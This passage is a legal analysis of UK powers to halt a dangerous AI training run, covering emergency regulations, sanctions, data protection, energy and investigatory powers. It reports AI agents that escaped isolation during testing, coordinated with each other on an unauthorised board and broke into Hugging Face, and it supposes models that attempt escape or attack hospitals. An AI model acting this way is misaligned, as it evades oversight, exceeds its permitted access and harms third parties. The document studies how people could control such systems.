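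Ministers' best argument is that an emergency is already occurring, so they don't need to rely on the words "about to occur". Section 19 defines an emergency as a situation that threatens damage, even if the damage has not started. A model that can help someone make a pathogen already exists, and it "may cause" loss of life. Parliament also allowed regulations to prevent an emergency's effects, which would make little sense if ministers had to wait for those effects.

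Ministers could also cite *A v Secretary of State for the Home Department*, which the House of Lords decided in December 2004, a month after the Act became law. Foreign terrorism suspects had challenged their detention without trial, and the judges had to decide whether there was a "public emergency threatening the life of the nation", a test from the European Convention on Human Rights. Only one of the nine judges rejected the government's view that there was, although ministers had not pointed to a specific attack expected within days. The suspects won on other grounds. In 2009 the European Court of Human Rights held in the same case that a state need not wait for disaster to strike before it acts.

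The lab would answer that this argument makes the words "about to occur" redundant. If any dangerous situation were already an emergency, Britain would have been in one continuously since 2004, because there has always been some risk of a flu pandemic or a major flood. Courts normally assume that Parliament included words for a reason, and in ordinary English "about to" means soon. The model is also still on the lab's own computers. Before it could harm anyone, someone would have to get hold of it, decide to use it to cause harm, and succeed.

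The lab's position is even stronger if ministers are relying on a prediction. Suppose the copy from day 40 is harmless, but AISI expects the finished model to be dangerous on day 100. Then the dangerous situation does not exist yet, and the damage would come later still. Official forecasts can raise the same problem. On 3 November 2026 the National Cyber Security Centre warned that AI-powered malware was highly likely to feature in a ransomware attack on critical infrastructure by 2028, according to IBTimes UK's *DWP Cyber Attack Raises AI Threat Fears* (2026). The warning is serious, but few people would describe an event up to two years away as about to occur.

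A court would probably prefer the lab's reading of the words and then defer to ministers on the facts. Emergency regulations can override Acts of Parliament, and judges tend to read such powers narrowly, as they did in *Ahmed*. Bassam's statement also supports the lab's reading, since he told the Lords that the conditions were there to ensure that a threat was credible. So ministers would need to show a believable route from this model to a listed harm in the near future. If they had expert evidence of one, a judge would be very reluctant to say that the experts were wrong.

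On that reading, the two test results in version A could lead to different outcomes. If the model has tried to escape and AISI thinks its next attempt could succeed, serious harm might follow within hours without any further human decision, and ministers would have a good case. If the model gives real help with weapons but its weights are secure and the lab has no plans to release it, their case would be weaker. It would become stronger if the lab announced a release date, or if the intelligence agencies learned that someone was trying to steal the weights.

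General warnings about AI, such as the November letter from AISI's directors, would not be enough for ministers to make emergency regulations, because such warnings concern the whole field rather than one model. The MPs proposing an AI "kill switch" have chosen a different threshold, "catastrophic risk", according to Computer Weekly's *MPs propose 'kill switch' to shut down rogue AI systems*.

### Two incidents from 2026

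#### The breach of Hugging Face

Hugging Face is an American company that hosts AI models and datasets for other developers. Between 11 and 13 July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability broke into Hugging Face's systems. The company disclosed the attack on 16 July, and on 20 July OpenAI found that its own agents had probably carried it out.

METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, reported in August that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised board. OpenAI had meant to keep the agents isolated. About 700 of them joined the attack. METR thought they were mainly trying to understand how the test was scored.

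The attack would almost certainly not have been an emergency under section 19. The agents broke into a technology company, and there is no public evidence that they threatened lives, hospitals or essential supplies in Britain. Ministers could have argued that 700 agents working together might go on to attack something more important. But the attack ended three days before Hugging Face made it public, so by then ministers would have struggled to show that regulations were urgently needed to stop it. Regulations would have been easier to justify if the agents had still been moving from one company to another when ministers found out.

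The incident would still be useful evidence in version A. A lab that called the risk of escape far-fetched would have to explain why its model was different from OpenAI's, whose agents got out of a test and into another company's computers without anyone telling them to.

#### The attack on the Department for Work and Pensions

The Department for Work and Pensions (DWP), which pays benefits and pensions, detected an incident on the night of Thursday 26 November and took a range of services offline as a precaution. On Friday the prime minister's office said there was no evidence of an attack on other departments. On Saturday the DWP confirmed that the cause was a deliberate attempt to break into its systems (Pylas, 2026, *U.K.'s biggest-spending government department confirms it was hit by a cyberattack*).

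Disruption of a supply of money is on the list. LondonLovesBusiness' *DWP restores Universal Credit platform after cyber attack* says that the DWP makes about 2.5 million payments a day, worth £1.3 billion, and that 8.4 million people were receiving Universal Credit, the main working-age benefit, in August. If those payments had stopped for a week, ministers could easily have shown serious damage to human welfare.

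Regular payments continued as normal and there was no evidence of customer data loss, according to the DWP's own account, *Temporary disruption to some DWP online services*. A student in Birmingham told the BBC that his Carer's Allowance had not arrived and that he had borrowed money from friends. But the department found nothing to link delays to the attack, and nobody has independently established the cause of his delay, according to IBTimes UK's *DWP Promises Funds Will Be 'Paid as Normal' After Cyber Attack*. Universal Credit was back online by the following Wednesday, though people making new claims still had to prove their identity by phone or in person. The state pension and child maintenance platforms returned a week after the attack, according to LBC's *State pensions and child maintenance back online after cyber attack on DWP*.

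For the first day or two, ministers could reasonably have argued that the attack threatened the supply of money, because they didn't yet know what the intruder had reached. Once they knew that payments were safe, that argument was much weaker. The war and terrorism limb would not have helped, because the government has not said who was responsible and nobody can establish the motive of an unknown attacker.

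Regulations seem to have been unnecessary even in those first days. The DWP controls its own computers and could disconnect them without any new law, and breaking into them was already a crime. Pat McFadden, the Work and Pensions Secretary, said payments were cleared several days in advance, so the department had some time to respond.

Burnham told MPs that the speed and nature of the attack suggested that AI tools had enabled it, but the government has not publicly identified the tools. Unless ministers knew which model the attackers used, they could not have connected the attack to a particular lab or training run. In other recent AI-assisted attacks, the National Cyber Security Centre found that the tools exploited old weaknesses and AI had made the attempts faster, cheaper and more persistent. Attackers can do that with existing models, so halting the training of a new one would not have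 protected the DWP.

### Why ministers have never used Part 2

The usual official explanation is that other laws work better. The Cabinet Office's *Civil Contingencies Act Post-Implementation Review 2022* (2022) describes the conditions for Part 2 as "deliberately stringent" and says the government relies first on emergency legislation for particular sectors, such as energy and water. Parliament has already examined those sector powers, and the companies they affect know about them. The review recommended no change to the Part 2 powers, and 77% of respondents to a question about the triple lock opposed changing it.

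The government came closest to using Part 2 in 2020, when it considered doing so for Covid-19. Instead, it imposed lockdowns in England through regulations under Part 2A of the Public Health (Control of Disease) Act 1984 and brought in a new law, the Coronavirus Act 2020, which went through Parliament in less than a week. Ministers kept using the public health power throughout the pandemic, even when Parliament was able to meet (obiterj, 2025).

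Jacob Rees-Mogg, then Leader of the House of Commons, told MPs that the problem did not qualify under Part 2 because the government had known about it too early. Others gave a practical reason for avoiding Part 2, which was that emergency regulations last for 30 days at most. In evidence to Parliament, one witness called monthly renewal of the pandemic powers "untenable". The witness also thought that an Act of Parliament was a better way to set up something as large as the furlough scheme, which had its legal basis in the Coronavirus Act and paid towards the wages of 11 million jobs.

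In *Parliamentary Scrutiny of the Government's handling of Covid-19* (2020), the Commons' Public Administration and Constitutional Affairs Committee was "not convinced" that ministers could not have used the 2004 Act, as quoted in Crisis Response Journal's *Covid 19 Reports*. It thought Part 2 could have provided a "stop-gap" while Parliament took longer over the Coronavirus Bill. The House of Lords Constitution Committee's *Report published on the use and scrutiny of emergency powers* did not focus on Part 2, but the committee's chair, Baroness Taylor, criticised ministers for making most of the new laws without Parliament's prior approval.

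In 2025, the official Covid-19 Inquiry recommended that the government review Part 2 and consider using it as a stop-gap in the early stages of a serious emergency, until Parliament could pass a more specific law. The UK government said it "broadly agrees" with the report's recommendations.

Section 21 requires the need for the regulations to be urgent, but it doesn't require the danger to be unforeseen. A danger discussed for years can become urgent in an afternoon if a test goes badly. If Rees-Mogg was right, the lab in version A would have a strong argument, because ministers have talked about losing control of AI since 2023 and can hardly claim that they didn't see the problem coming. But a court would probably not hold the government's slowness against it, although a judge might ask why ministers couldn't put a short bill through Parliament that week, as they did in 2020.

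The other reason ministers avoided Part 2 in 2020 was that they had a public health law that plainly covered an epidemic. That reason is less relevant to AI, because the export and investment Acts do not cover training nearly so clearly. The committee's stop-gap would suit version A quite well, since ministers could make regulations on day 41 and bring in a bill while those regulations were in force.

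In July 2026 the Cabinet Office began a new review of the Act and asked the public whether the triple lock was still appropriate. It stopped taking responses on 4 October and promised to reply within 12 weeks, by 27 December. Changing the conditions would take another Act of Parliament.

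## What could emergency regulations order, and for how long?

If ministers can show that there is an emergency, they have much wider powers than under the export and investment Acts. Under section 22 of the Civil Contingencies Act 2004, emergency regulations can do anything an Act of Parliament could do, as long as the person making them thinks the provision is appropriate for dealing with the emergency. The regulations can ban "other specified activities", which would easily cover training a model. The government would not have to argue that two racks are different places, as it might under the export Act, or that a lease is an acquisition, as it might under the investment Act. But the regulations last 30 days at most, and the penalties for breaching them are lower than under the other two Acts.

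### Powers and limits

Emergency regulations can let a minister or any other named person give orders, including spoken ones. They can let officials requisition, confiscate or destroy property, with or without compensation. They can also override other Acts and private contracts, so if a landlord switched off a tenant's machines, ministers could protect the landlord from a claim for breach of the lease. In an extreme case, the armed forces could help enforce the regulations.

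In version B of the example run, where agents are disrupting hospitals and payment systems, ministers could requisition the lab's chips and use them to look for the software flaws the agents exploit. Requisitioning the chips would stop the training as a side effect, and its connection with the emergency would be obvious. But somebody would have to take over an unfamiliar cluster within days, and AISI's technical staff would already be busy with the agents.

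Under section 23, whoever makes the regulations must be satisfied that each provision is appropriate and that its effect is in due proportion to the part of the emergency it deals with. The section also prevents regulations from banning strikes, imposing military service, or amending the Human Rights Act 1998 or Part 2 of the 2004 Act, so ministers could not use them to remove the 30-day limit. According to the government's *Civil Contingencies Act 2004 Explanatory Notes* (2004), its legislative drafters advised that regulations also could not make substantive changes to other laws of constitutional significance.

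The lab would probably challenge the training ban as disproportionate. It could offer to seal its saved copies and let an inspector watch the run, and ask why that was not enough. Ministers would answer that they had hours to decide, and that a pause of a few weeks does limited harm. They should still put the ban and the order to switch off the agents in separate provisions, so that the order would still apply if a judge quashed the ban.

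### What the regulations would have to say

The Cabinet Office tells emergency planners not to assume that Part 2 powers will be available, so there may be no draft ready for an AI emergency. For version B, the regulations would open with the required statement about the disruption and the model behind it. The rest might go roughly like this:

1. **Area.** The regulations apply throughout England. A senior minister must appoint a coordinator for each of its nine regions.
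2. **Ban.** Nobody may use a computer in England to adjust the weights of the model or of any copy of it.
3. **Lab.** Within an hour of receiving notice, the lab must end the run and switch off every agent based on the model that it can reach.
4. **Data centre operator.** The operator must immediately disconnect the lab's storage from outside networks. If the run has not ended within the hour, it must cut the power to the lab's machines, but keep other customers running.
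5. **Saved copies.** Nobody may copy, move, use or destroy a saved copy without an inspector's permission. Within 24 hours, the lab must list every copy, including those abroad, and everyone who can open it.
6. **Inspectors.** AISI staff and engineers named by the Secretary of State may enter the site, read its logs and meters, and give written or spoken directions.
7. **Offences.** Anyone who disobeys the regulations or a direction, or obstructs an inspector, commits an offence.
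8. **Expiry.** The regulations end after 30 days, or earlier if the Secretary of State is satisfied that the lab has contained the agents.

The coordinators look odd in a law about one building, but section 24 requires them for every region the regulations cover.

The ban refers to adjusting weights because the lab might otherwise stop "training" and continue with "fine-tuning" or "research". It would not stop the lab from training a different model on the same chips. Ministers could ban every large run at the site, but they would have to explain how a new model unconnected to the agents made the emergency worse.

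The sixth provision would give AISI a right of entry, which it has never had. Checking that the run had stopped would be fairly easy, because the site's power consumption would fall sharply when thousands of chips went idle. Checking that the list of copies was complete would be much harder. An inspector could search the storage in the building, but neither that search nor the site's power consumption would reveal an unlisted copy on a server in another country.

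### A small penalty for a large company

Emergency regulations can create only three kinds of offence: disobeying the regulations, disobeying a direction given under them, and obstructing someone who is carrying them out. Cases go to a magistrates' court, or to a sheriff in Scotland. The maximum prison sentence is three months, compared with five years under the National Security and Investment Act and ten under the Export Control Act.

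Section 23 also limits fines to "level 5 on the standard scale", which was £5,000 when Parliament passed the Act. The lab in the example loses roughly $2 million for each day its data centre stands idle, so a £5,000 fine would cost it about as much as five minutes of downtime. Even if each day of disobedience were a separate offence, 60 days of fines would total £300,000, less than the lab would lose in five hours of downtime.

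This cap probably no longer applies in England and Wales. Section 85 of the *Legal Aid, Sentencing and Punishment of Offenders Act 2012* replaced maximum fines of £5,000 or more in magistrates' courts with unlimited ones. It did the same for powers to create new offences with fines of that size, such as the power in Part 2 of the Civil Contingencies Act. Both changes took effect on 12 March 2015, according to Kingsley Napley's *Unlimited fines in the Magistrates’ Courts* (2015). The *Fines on Summary Conviction Regulations 2015* keep limits for listed customs, excise and tax offences, but do not list the Civil Contingencies Act. No court has tested this reading, because nobody has ever made emergency regulations under the Act. The 2015 regulations do not change fines in Scotland and Northern Ireland, so the old cap would still apply to a lab that disobeyed there.

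An unlimited fine would be a better deterrent, though magistrates must consider the seriousness of the offence and the offender's means. The case might also not reach them until the model was finished. Prison might worry people at the site more, since few data centre managers would risk three months in jail to finish a customer's model. The regulations should therefore put duties on individuals, such as the manager on shift and the lab's English directors. Many Acts make directors guilty of their company's offence if they agreed to it, but section 23's short list of offences may not allow the regulations to do the same.

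Ministers could also go to the High Court, where the Attorney General can ask for an injunction against someone who is openly breaking the criminal law. In 1984 the House of Lords approved an injunction that Stoke-on-Trent council had obtained against the retailer B&Q, which kept opening illegally on Sundays because the fines did not deter it. Disobeying an injunction is contempt of court, for which a person can be jailed for up to two years and a company can have its assets seized, so an injunction would probably deter the lab more than the regulations themselves.

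### Version B, day by day

According to the 2004 notes, the Home Secretary would usually take charge of emergency regulations, but another minister would lead if the emergency fell within their area. If there was no time for an Order in Council, Narayan, the AI minister, could sign the regulations himself only if he also held one of the senior offices named in the Act.

Suppose ministers make the regulations on day 41 and lay them before Parliament the same day. The Act requires ministers to lay regulations as soon as reasonably practicable.

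| Day | What happens | If the halt ends here |
|---|---|---|
| 41 | The regulations take effect and the run stops, with 60 days of computing left | |
| 45 | Last day for Parliament to meet if it was away for longer than this | |
| 47 | Last day for both Houses to approve the regulations | The run restarts on day 48 and finishes on day 107 |
| 70 | The approved regulations expire at midnight | The run restarts on day 71 and finishes on day 130 |
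| 71 | Ministers make and lay a second set | |
| 77 | Last day for both Houses to approve the second set | The run restarts on day 78 and finishes on day 137 |
| 100 | The second set expires; the lab had originally planned to finish today | The run restarts on day 101 and finishes on day 160 |

Two sets of regulations would stop the run for 60 days, but the lab would still have its copy from day 40 and could do the remaining 60 days of computing after the regulations expired. To keep the run stopped for a year, ministers would need 13 sets of regulations and 26 votes in Parliament.

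They would also have to satisfy the three conditions each time. In version B, the first would be easy to meet, because it is enough that an emergency "has occurred". The other two would become harder once the hospitals were working again and the lab had switched off its agents, because ministers would have to explain why a training ban was still necessary and urgent. In version A, where the only event is a worrying test result, 30 days without an incident would make it harder to argue that an emergency was about to occur.

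Either House can end the regulations by not approving them within the seven days. This gives the House of Lords an unusual veto, since it can usually only delay a government bill and by convention almost never rejects regulations. The two Houses can also agree to amend the regulations or cancel them early. The lab could therefore lobby MPs and peers for an exception as well as going to court. The Act does not stop ministers from making new regulations after Parliament has refused to approve the first set, but a court would examine that decision very closely.

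Some lawyers, including a former Supreme Court judge, wanted the government to use Part 2 during the pandemic because of this control by Parliament, according to Solicitors Journal's *Public health emergency powers and the rule of law*. The article also reports that a commission on public health emergency powers concluded that the Act would not suit most such emergencies.

Emergency regulations suit a halt to one training run better than they suit a pandemic, if ministers use the first 30 days to get an Act passed. They would need a bill ready by about day 60. The time limits may change, because the government has promised to consider adjusting the safeguards in its review of the Civil Contingencies Act, which is due to reach Parliament by March 2027.

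### The lab goes to court

Emergency regulations can override an Act, but they have less protection in court than an Act. If an Act violates Convention rights, which are the European Convention rights that the Human Rights Act brings into UK law, a judge can declare it incompatible but cannot quash it. Section 30 treats emergency regulations as subordinate legislation under the Human Rights Act, even if they amend an Act, so a judge can quash them. Putting the halt into an Act would remove the risk of quashing as well as the 30-day limit.

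Ministers must also consider the importance of keeping the courts able to hear challenges to the regulations. The lab could seek judicial review on day 41, arguing that there was no emergency, that the training ban was unrelated to the emergency, or that the ban was disproportionate.

The courts can move quickly. In 2019 the Supreme Court ruled against Boris Johnson's suspension of Parliament 27 days after he had advised the Queen to order it. But a challenge to the first English lockdown took much longer. The Court of Appeal rejected it in December 2020, months after ministers had replaced the rules. In version B, a judge would be unlikely to suspend the regulations before a full hearing, because the lab would be losing money while patients might be losing treatment. The lab might argue that it could never recover the money, since English law gives no general right to damages when ministers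 act unlawfully, but that would probably not be enough.

### Property and compensation

The Convention protects the lab's chips, lease and weights as its possessions. The European Court of Human Rights distinguishes between taking property and controlling its use. A state that takes property normally has to pay an amount reasonably related to its value, but one that only restricts its use can sometimes strike the required fair balance without paying anything.

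A 30-day halt is a restriction on use, so the lab might get no compensation for about $60 million of idle time. Ministers could offer to pay some of it to make the halt easier to defend. If they confiscated the saved copies, they would have to pay in most cases, because although section 22 allows confiscation without compensation, ministers must also be satisfied that the regulations respect Convention rights.

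If the government destroyed a lab's model weights in an emergency, the lab might have a good claim for compensation, but Parliament could remove it. In 1942 British forces blew up the Burmah Oil Company's installations near Rangoon to keep them from the advancing Japanese army. The House of Lords held in 1964 that the government owed the company compensation because the forces had acted under the royal prerogative, the powers that the Crown still holds without an Act of Parliament. Parliament then passed the War Damage Act 1965, which retrospectively removed the company's right to compensation.

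Destroying the saved copies of the model is the only measure whose effects would outlast the regulations. Section 26 provides that when the regulations lapse, anything already done under them stands. The ban on training would end at midnight on day 70, but if officials had wiped every saved copy, the lab would have to start training again from day 1. A court would probably find that disproportionate, since sealing the copies would protect the public just as well for 30 days. Wiping them would also destroy evidence that AISI needed to understand the agents, and it would achieve nothing if the lab had a copy abroad.

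### Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland

The devolved governments would have no veto. Ministers must consult them before making regulations that relate to their part of the UK, unless the matter is urgent, but the regulations are valid even if ministers fail to do so. The Act does not require any consultation for a ban confined to England.

Version B would be difficult to confine to England, though, because the agents might also be in Scottish hospitals and the lab might have a saved copy in a Welsh data centre. Regulations for the whole UK would need 12 coordinators, one for each English region and one each for Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland. Ministers would also want help from the devolved governments, which run their own health services. The UK government invites them to meetings of COBR, its crisis committee, when an emergency could affect them, but the chair makes the decisions.

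### Making the halt work

In the example, ministers know which lab to order because it has already refused their request to stop. In a real attack, they would first have to trace the agents to a model, then the model to a building. No UK law requires labs to register large training runs. The local electricity network company would know which customers were using 100 megawatts, and emergency regulations could require it to name them.

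Under the Statutory Instruments Act 1946, someone accused of breaking regulations that the government had not yet published has a defence, unless officials had taken reasonable steps to tell them or others affected. Officials would therefore need to phone the lab and the data centre operator as soon as the minister signed the regulations. They should call the operator first, because the lab could send a saved copy of the model abroad in little over an hour.

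The operator is probably more reliable than the lab, because it has a building and other customers in Britain and owns none of the model. Its staff could cut off the lab's storage and power without the lab's cooperation. If they refused, officials could enter with the police and an engineer, but would need to know which circuits also served a hospital or a bank. Switching off the mains would not be enough if backup generators took over. A shutdown would work much better if the equipment for it were already in place.

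Even perfect compliance in England might not end the run, because the lab knew before day 41 that ministers wanted it stopped and had plenty of time to send a copy of the model to another country. To continue there, the lab would need a similar number of free chips, and its engineers would have to adapt the run to a different cluster. That might delay the model by weeks, which may be as much as ministers could realistically expect from 30-day regulations.

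### A UK lab with computers overseas

Emergency regulations would have a weaker legal basis for controlling a London lab's computers if those computers were in Iowa. Section 22 mentions the sea around Britain and the continental shelf but not other countries, and courts usually assume that British law applies only in the UK unless Parliament has clearly said otherwise. Ministers could argue that the regulations can do anything an Act of Parliament can, including regulating what British companies do abroad. Regulating what people do in London would be legally safer.

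Ministers could ban staff in the UK from working on the run or sending commands to the computers in Iowa. They could seal any weights and passwords held in Britain, and make the British company say where the other copies were. They could order its directors to do everything in their power to stop the run. This would work quite well if an independent British company had rented the Iowa chips, because its engineers could end the run with a command from London, and the American cloud company would have no reason to object.

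An emergency order to stop a training run would work badly against a company like Google DeepMind, whose American parent could hand the run to its own staff. British ministers would then have to ask the US government to stop it.

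## Does any other Act in force give a way to stop a run?

Because emergency regulations need an emergency and soon lapse, a minister's lawyers would also look for an ordinary power, meant for something else, that could be used against a data centre. They might try the Data Protection Act 2018, the Energy Act 1976, the Electricity Act 1989, the Sanctions and Anti-Money Laundering Act 2018, the Investigatory Powers Act 2016 or the Health and Safety at Work etc. Act 1974. None of these depends on an export or a takeover, and some have very wide wording. The lab's best argument would often be about ministers' purpose in using them.

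### The rule against improper purposes

Someone who holds a power for one purpose may not use it for another. *Padfield* is the usual authority for this rule, and *Congreve v Home Office* (1976) is an example. The price of a colour television licence was about to rise from £12 to £18, and thousands of people renewed early to pay the old price. The Act let the Home Secretary revoke licences and didn't say when he could do so. He threatened to revoke the licences renewed early unless the holders paid the extra £6. The Court of Appeal held that this was unlawful, because Parliament had not given him the power for the purpose of collecting money.

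Ministers have more freedom to act if they also have a proper reason. In 1962 the United States wanted Britain to return Robert Soblen, who had fled after an American court convicted him of spying for the Soviet Union. The extradition treaty did not cover espionage, so the Home Secretary ordered him deported on a flight to America. The Court of Appeal upheld the order because the minister could genuinely have thought that Britain was better off without Soblen. In later cases with mixed motives, judges have often asked whether the improper motive materially influenced the decision.

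The lab would have little difficulty proving the government's motive. In judicial review, the government has to explain its decision candidly and disclose relevant documents. If it issued an order about saving electricity the morning after the lab refused to stop, a judge would ask it to explain the timing.

| Power | Who holds it | What sets it off | Is stopping a dangerous model a proper purpose? |
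|---|---|---|---|
| Data protection enforcement notice, section 149 | Information Commissioner | A breach of data protection law | No |
| Energy Act order, section 1 | Secretary of State | A wish to conserve energy, or a declared supply emergency | No |
| Electricity Act direction, section 96 | Secretary of State | A threat to electricity installations or supplies | No |
| Sanctions regulations, section 1 | Secretary of State or Treasury | Any of several purposes, including national security | Yes |
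| National security notice, section 252 | Secretary of State, with a judge's approval | National security | Probably, within limits |
| Prohibition notice, section 22 | Health and safety inspector | A risk of serious personal injury | Yes, if the danger is physical injury |

### Data protection notices

The Information Commissioner, who regulates the use of personal data, can issue a notice banning an organisation from processing such data, either entirely or for a particular purpose such as training. Frontier models learn from web text, which contains a lot of personal data. A lab could not quickly and reliably remove it from trillions of words, so a ban would probably stop the example run until the lab found cleaner data. The notice could also bind a cloud company that handles the data on the lab's behalf. An appeal normally suspends a notice, but if the Commissioner gives reasons for urgency,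 the lab may have as little as 24 hours to comply.

The Commissioner must first find a breach, such as using people's data without a lawful basis or skipping the impact assessment that risky processing requires. Training a model that can help with a biological weapon is not a breach in itself. The notice can require only what the Commissioner considers appropriate for remedying the breach, so a lab that filtered its data or completed its assessment could ask for the ban to end. Ministers cannot give a notice, and the law forbids the Commissioner to take instructions from them.

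Britain's best-known pause in AI training on privacy grounds happened without a notice. In June 2024 the Commissioner's office asked Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, to pause its plan to train its models on British adults' public posts, and Meta did. In September Meta announced that it would go ahead, with a simpler form for users who objected. The office said that it had not approved the plan and would monitor it. The pause took away one source of data for three months, but Meta kept building models, and in July it released Llama 3.1, its largest until then.

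A company can contest an order from the Commissioner for years. In 2022 the Commissioner ordered Clearview AI, an American face-recognition company, to stop using photographs of UK residents and delete those it held. A tribunal overturned the order in 2023 because it thought the Commissioner had no jurisdiction, and a higher tribunal revived the case in October 2025.

In version B, agents that read patients' records might give the Commissioner a genuine privacy case, but the natural remedy would be to stop the agents rather than the training. In version C, the rules on sending personal data abroad would apply to the weights only if the weights contain personal data. Regulators disagree about whether they do. Hamburg's data protection authority said in 2024 that large language models do not store personal data, but the European Data Protection Board said later that year that the answer depends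 on the model.

A ban would survive judicial review if the Commissioner imposed it out of concern for privacy, even if ministers welcomed the result. A Commissioner who used a missing assessment as a pretext to stop a dangerous model would be using the power for an improper purpose, as the Home Secretary did in *Congreve*.

### Electricity

Section 1 of the *Energy Act 1976* lets the Secretary of State prohibit the use of electricity by order. In normal times the purpose of the order must be to conserve energy, and the minister must first consult organisations representing those affected. An order against the example run would save energy, since the remaining 60 days at 100 megawatts would use 144 gigawatt-hours, roughly what 50,000 homes use in a year.

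But the government is encouraging data centres to use more electricity. Clark and colleagues estimate that data centres use about 2.5% of UK electricity and expect their consumption to rise fourfold by 2030. They also report that data centres in AI Growth Zones will get faster grid connections and lower energy bills. A judge would find it hard to believe that ministers were switching off one data centre to save power while making power cheaper for others. A general limit on very large computing loads would be easier to defend, especially if supplies were tight, and it might restrict frontier training as a side effect.

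Much stronger powers become available if an Order in Council declares an actual or threatened emergency affecting fuel or electricity supplies. Under section 2, the minister could then ban a business from using electricity "for specified purposes", so a direction could let the lab run its cooling and security but not its training. The declaration lapses after 28 days unless both Houses approve it. With approval it can last 12 months, and Parliament can renew it. During the three-day week of 1974, ministers used an earlier Act to limit most businesses to using electricity on three days a week.

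Such a direction would cover electricity from the lab's own generators, and the Act also covers their fuel, so it would be harder to evade than cutting the lab's grid cable. But version B involves attacks on hospitals and payments, not the power supply. If the agents attacked the grid next, ministers could make the declaration, but would then have to explain why this customer should be cut off first. The run uses about 0.3% of the country's electricity, so stopping it would help a little in a shortage.

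Section 96 of the Electricity Act 1989 can be left aside. It lets ministers give directions to generators, network companies and suppliers, but it covers a civil emergency only if the emergency may disrupt electricity supplies, and none of the three versions involves such a disruption.

### Sanctions

Sanctions under the 2018 Act don't require a foreign target. In January 2025 the Treasury froze the assets of Blood and Honour, a neo-Nazi group, under regulations aimed at terrorism with a link to the UK. The Act's permitted purposes extend well beyond foreign policy and terrorism and include national security.

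Sanctions regulations describe the conduct that can attract sanctions, and ministers then name people or companies they have reasonable grounds to suspect of being involved in it. No existing regulations cover training a dangerous model. The closest are the cyber sanctions regulations of 2020, which the government has used against Russian and Chinese hackers. They extend to people who supply technology that could contribute to an attack, so in version B ministers might argue that they apply to the lab, even though it never meant its agents to attack anyone.

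In version A, ministers would have to make new regulations, which they could do on the same day as naming the lab. Both Houses would then have to approve the regulations within 28 days. Once approved, the regulations would have no expiry date.

Sanctions regulations deal with money, travel, trade, ships and aircraft, so they could not directly order the lab to stop computing. However, once ministers had frozen the lab's assets, nobody in the UK could handle its money without a licence, so the lab could not pay its rent, its electricity bill or its engineers. The Act allows prison sentences of up to ten years for breaking sanctions. The ban also covers providing "economic resources", which include assets of almost any kind. A landlord who kept supplying chips to a company that would use them to make a product for sale would probably be breaking the law, and few landlords would wait for a court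 ruling before stopping.

A freeze would also prevent the lab from paying security guards or the staff trying to contain its agents. The Treasury could license those payments while refusing to license payments for training. Ministers would need to choose the target carefully. Sanctions on a company normally extend to the companies it owns or controls, so naming the American parent could freeze every British business in the group.

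The purpose rule would help the lab less here than against most of the other powers, because ministers could state their real reason and point to it in the Act. *Ahmed* would not help it much either, because Parliament has now expressly authorised asset freezes. In July 2025 the Supreme Court upheld sanctions on Eugene Shvidler, a businessman with British citizenship, and gave ministers wide latitude in judging whether the measures were proportionate, although Lord Leggatt dissented.

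The lab could still argue that sanctions are for people the government cannot otherwise reach, and that Parliament could instead regulate a company renting a building in England. The court might consider this when judging proportionality. I suspect ministers would worry more about damage to foreign relations, because they would be putting an American AI company under the same kind of restrictions as Russian hackers.

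### National security notices

Section 252 of the Investigatory Powers Act lets a Secretary of State require a telecommunications operator in the UK to take steps the minister considers necessary for national security. The steps must be proportionate, and a Judicial Commissioner, a serving or former senior judge, must approve the decision first. The Act is mainly about surveillance, but its examples of such steps include helping to deal with an emergency. The Home Office's *Notices regime code of practice* (2025) says a notice may also ask an operator not to do something.

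A data centre or an AI lab could well be an operator. Section 261 covers anyone who controls a system in the UK that exists to help transmit communications, and "communication" includes data of any description. The Home Office's code says cloud services are covered. The Home Office's *Definition of CD* (2021), a guide for officials who request communications data, also counts every website owner, taxi companies and food delivery services as operators. A lab that offers a chatbot to people in Britain would easily qualify on that view.

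Even a lab with no customers might count, because the definition includes private networks and messages between machines, according to *The UK Investigatory Powers Act 2016* by the law firm Bird & Bird. The chips in a training run exchange data over a very fast private network. A landlord who provides only space and power would have a better argument for being outside the Act, though many also provide network connections.

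The lab would reply that being an operator doesn't make everything it does a telecommunications matter. The 2025 code partly supports this, because it treats application and website providers as operators only insofar as they provide a telecommunications service. On that reading, ministers could give orders about the lab's chatbot or its connections but not about the model it was training. The wording of section 252 has no such limit, but a court might read one in, for the reasons that defeated the government in *Ahmed*.

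Ministers' actions also suggest doubts about how far the power goes. When they wanted mobile networks to remove equipment made by the Chinese company Huawei, they asked Parliament for a new power, which it granted in the Telecommunications (Security) Act 2021. They are now asking, in the Cyber Bill, for another that would cover organisations including data centres.

The procedure would also make it hard to stop a run quickly. The minister must consult the operator before giving a notice and consider the cost and technical feasibility of complying. The operator can then ask for a review. According to the Home Office's *National security notices code of practice* (2018), which the 2025 code replaced, the operator need not obey the disputed parts until the review is over. The review involves a technical board and a Judicial Commissioner, so it could easily use up much of the lab's remaining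 60 days. A person who ignores a notice faces a civil court order. The notice lasts two years unless ministers renew it.

Operators must also keep notices secret unless the minister allows disclosure, and section 255 makes this duty enforceable in court. The lab's English subsidiary might therefore have to stop a run without telling its parent company why. A government trying to reassure the public that it had dealt with a dangerous model would presumably allow disclosure.

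The Judicial Commissioner would consider the purpose rule before the notice took effect, because the Commissioner has to apply the same principles as a court in judicial review. Ministers would have their best chance with an order about communications. In version B, they could tell the data centre's operator to disconnect the lab's storage from outside networks, which would help contain the agents. In version C, they could tell it not to carry a large upload of weights. Both orders would fit what Parliament seems to have intended, but neither would stop the chips from training. In version B, a Judicial Commissioner might approve a notice ordering the lab to end the run, but I wouldn't expect that in version A.

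### Prohibition notices

Health and safety inspectors can stop an activity without going to a minister or a court. Section 22 of the *Health and Safety at Work etc. Act 1974* lets them issue a prohibition notice if they think the activity involves, or will involve, a risk of serious personal injury. The notice can take effect at once and lasts until someone deals with the risk. Gateley's *Served with a prohibition notice*, a law firm's guide for businesses, notes that it also goes on a public register. Disobeying it can lead to up to two years in prison and an unlimited fine.

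The Act also requires an employer to run its business so that, as far as reasonably practicable, it does not expose people other than its employees to risks to their health or safety. In 2007 a jury convicted the Metropolitan Police of breaking that duty after its officers shot Jean Charles de Menezes, an innocent man they had mistaken for a suicide bomber. In a 1993 case about bacteria in the Science Museum's cooling towers, the Court of Appeal held that prosecutors need only show a possibility of danger, not that anyone was exposed to it.

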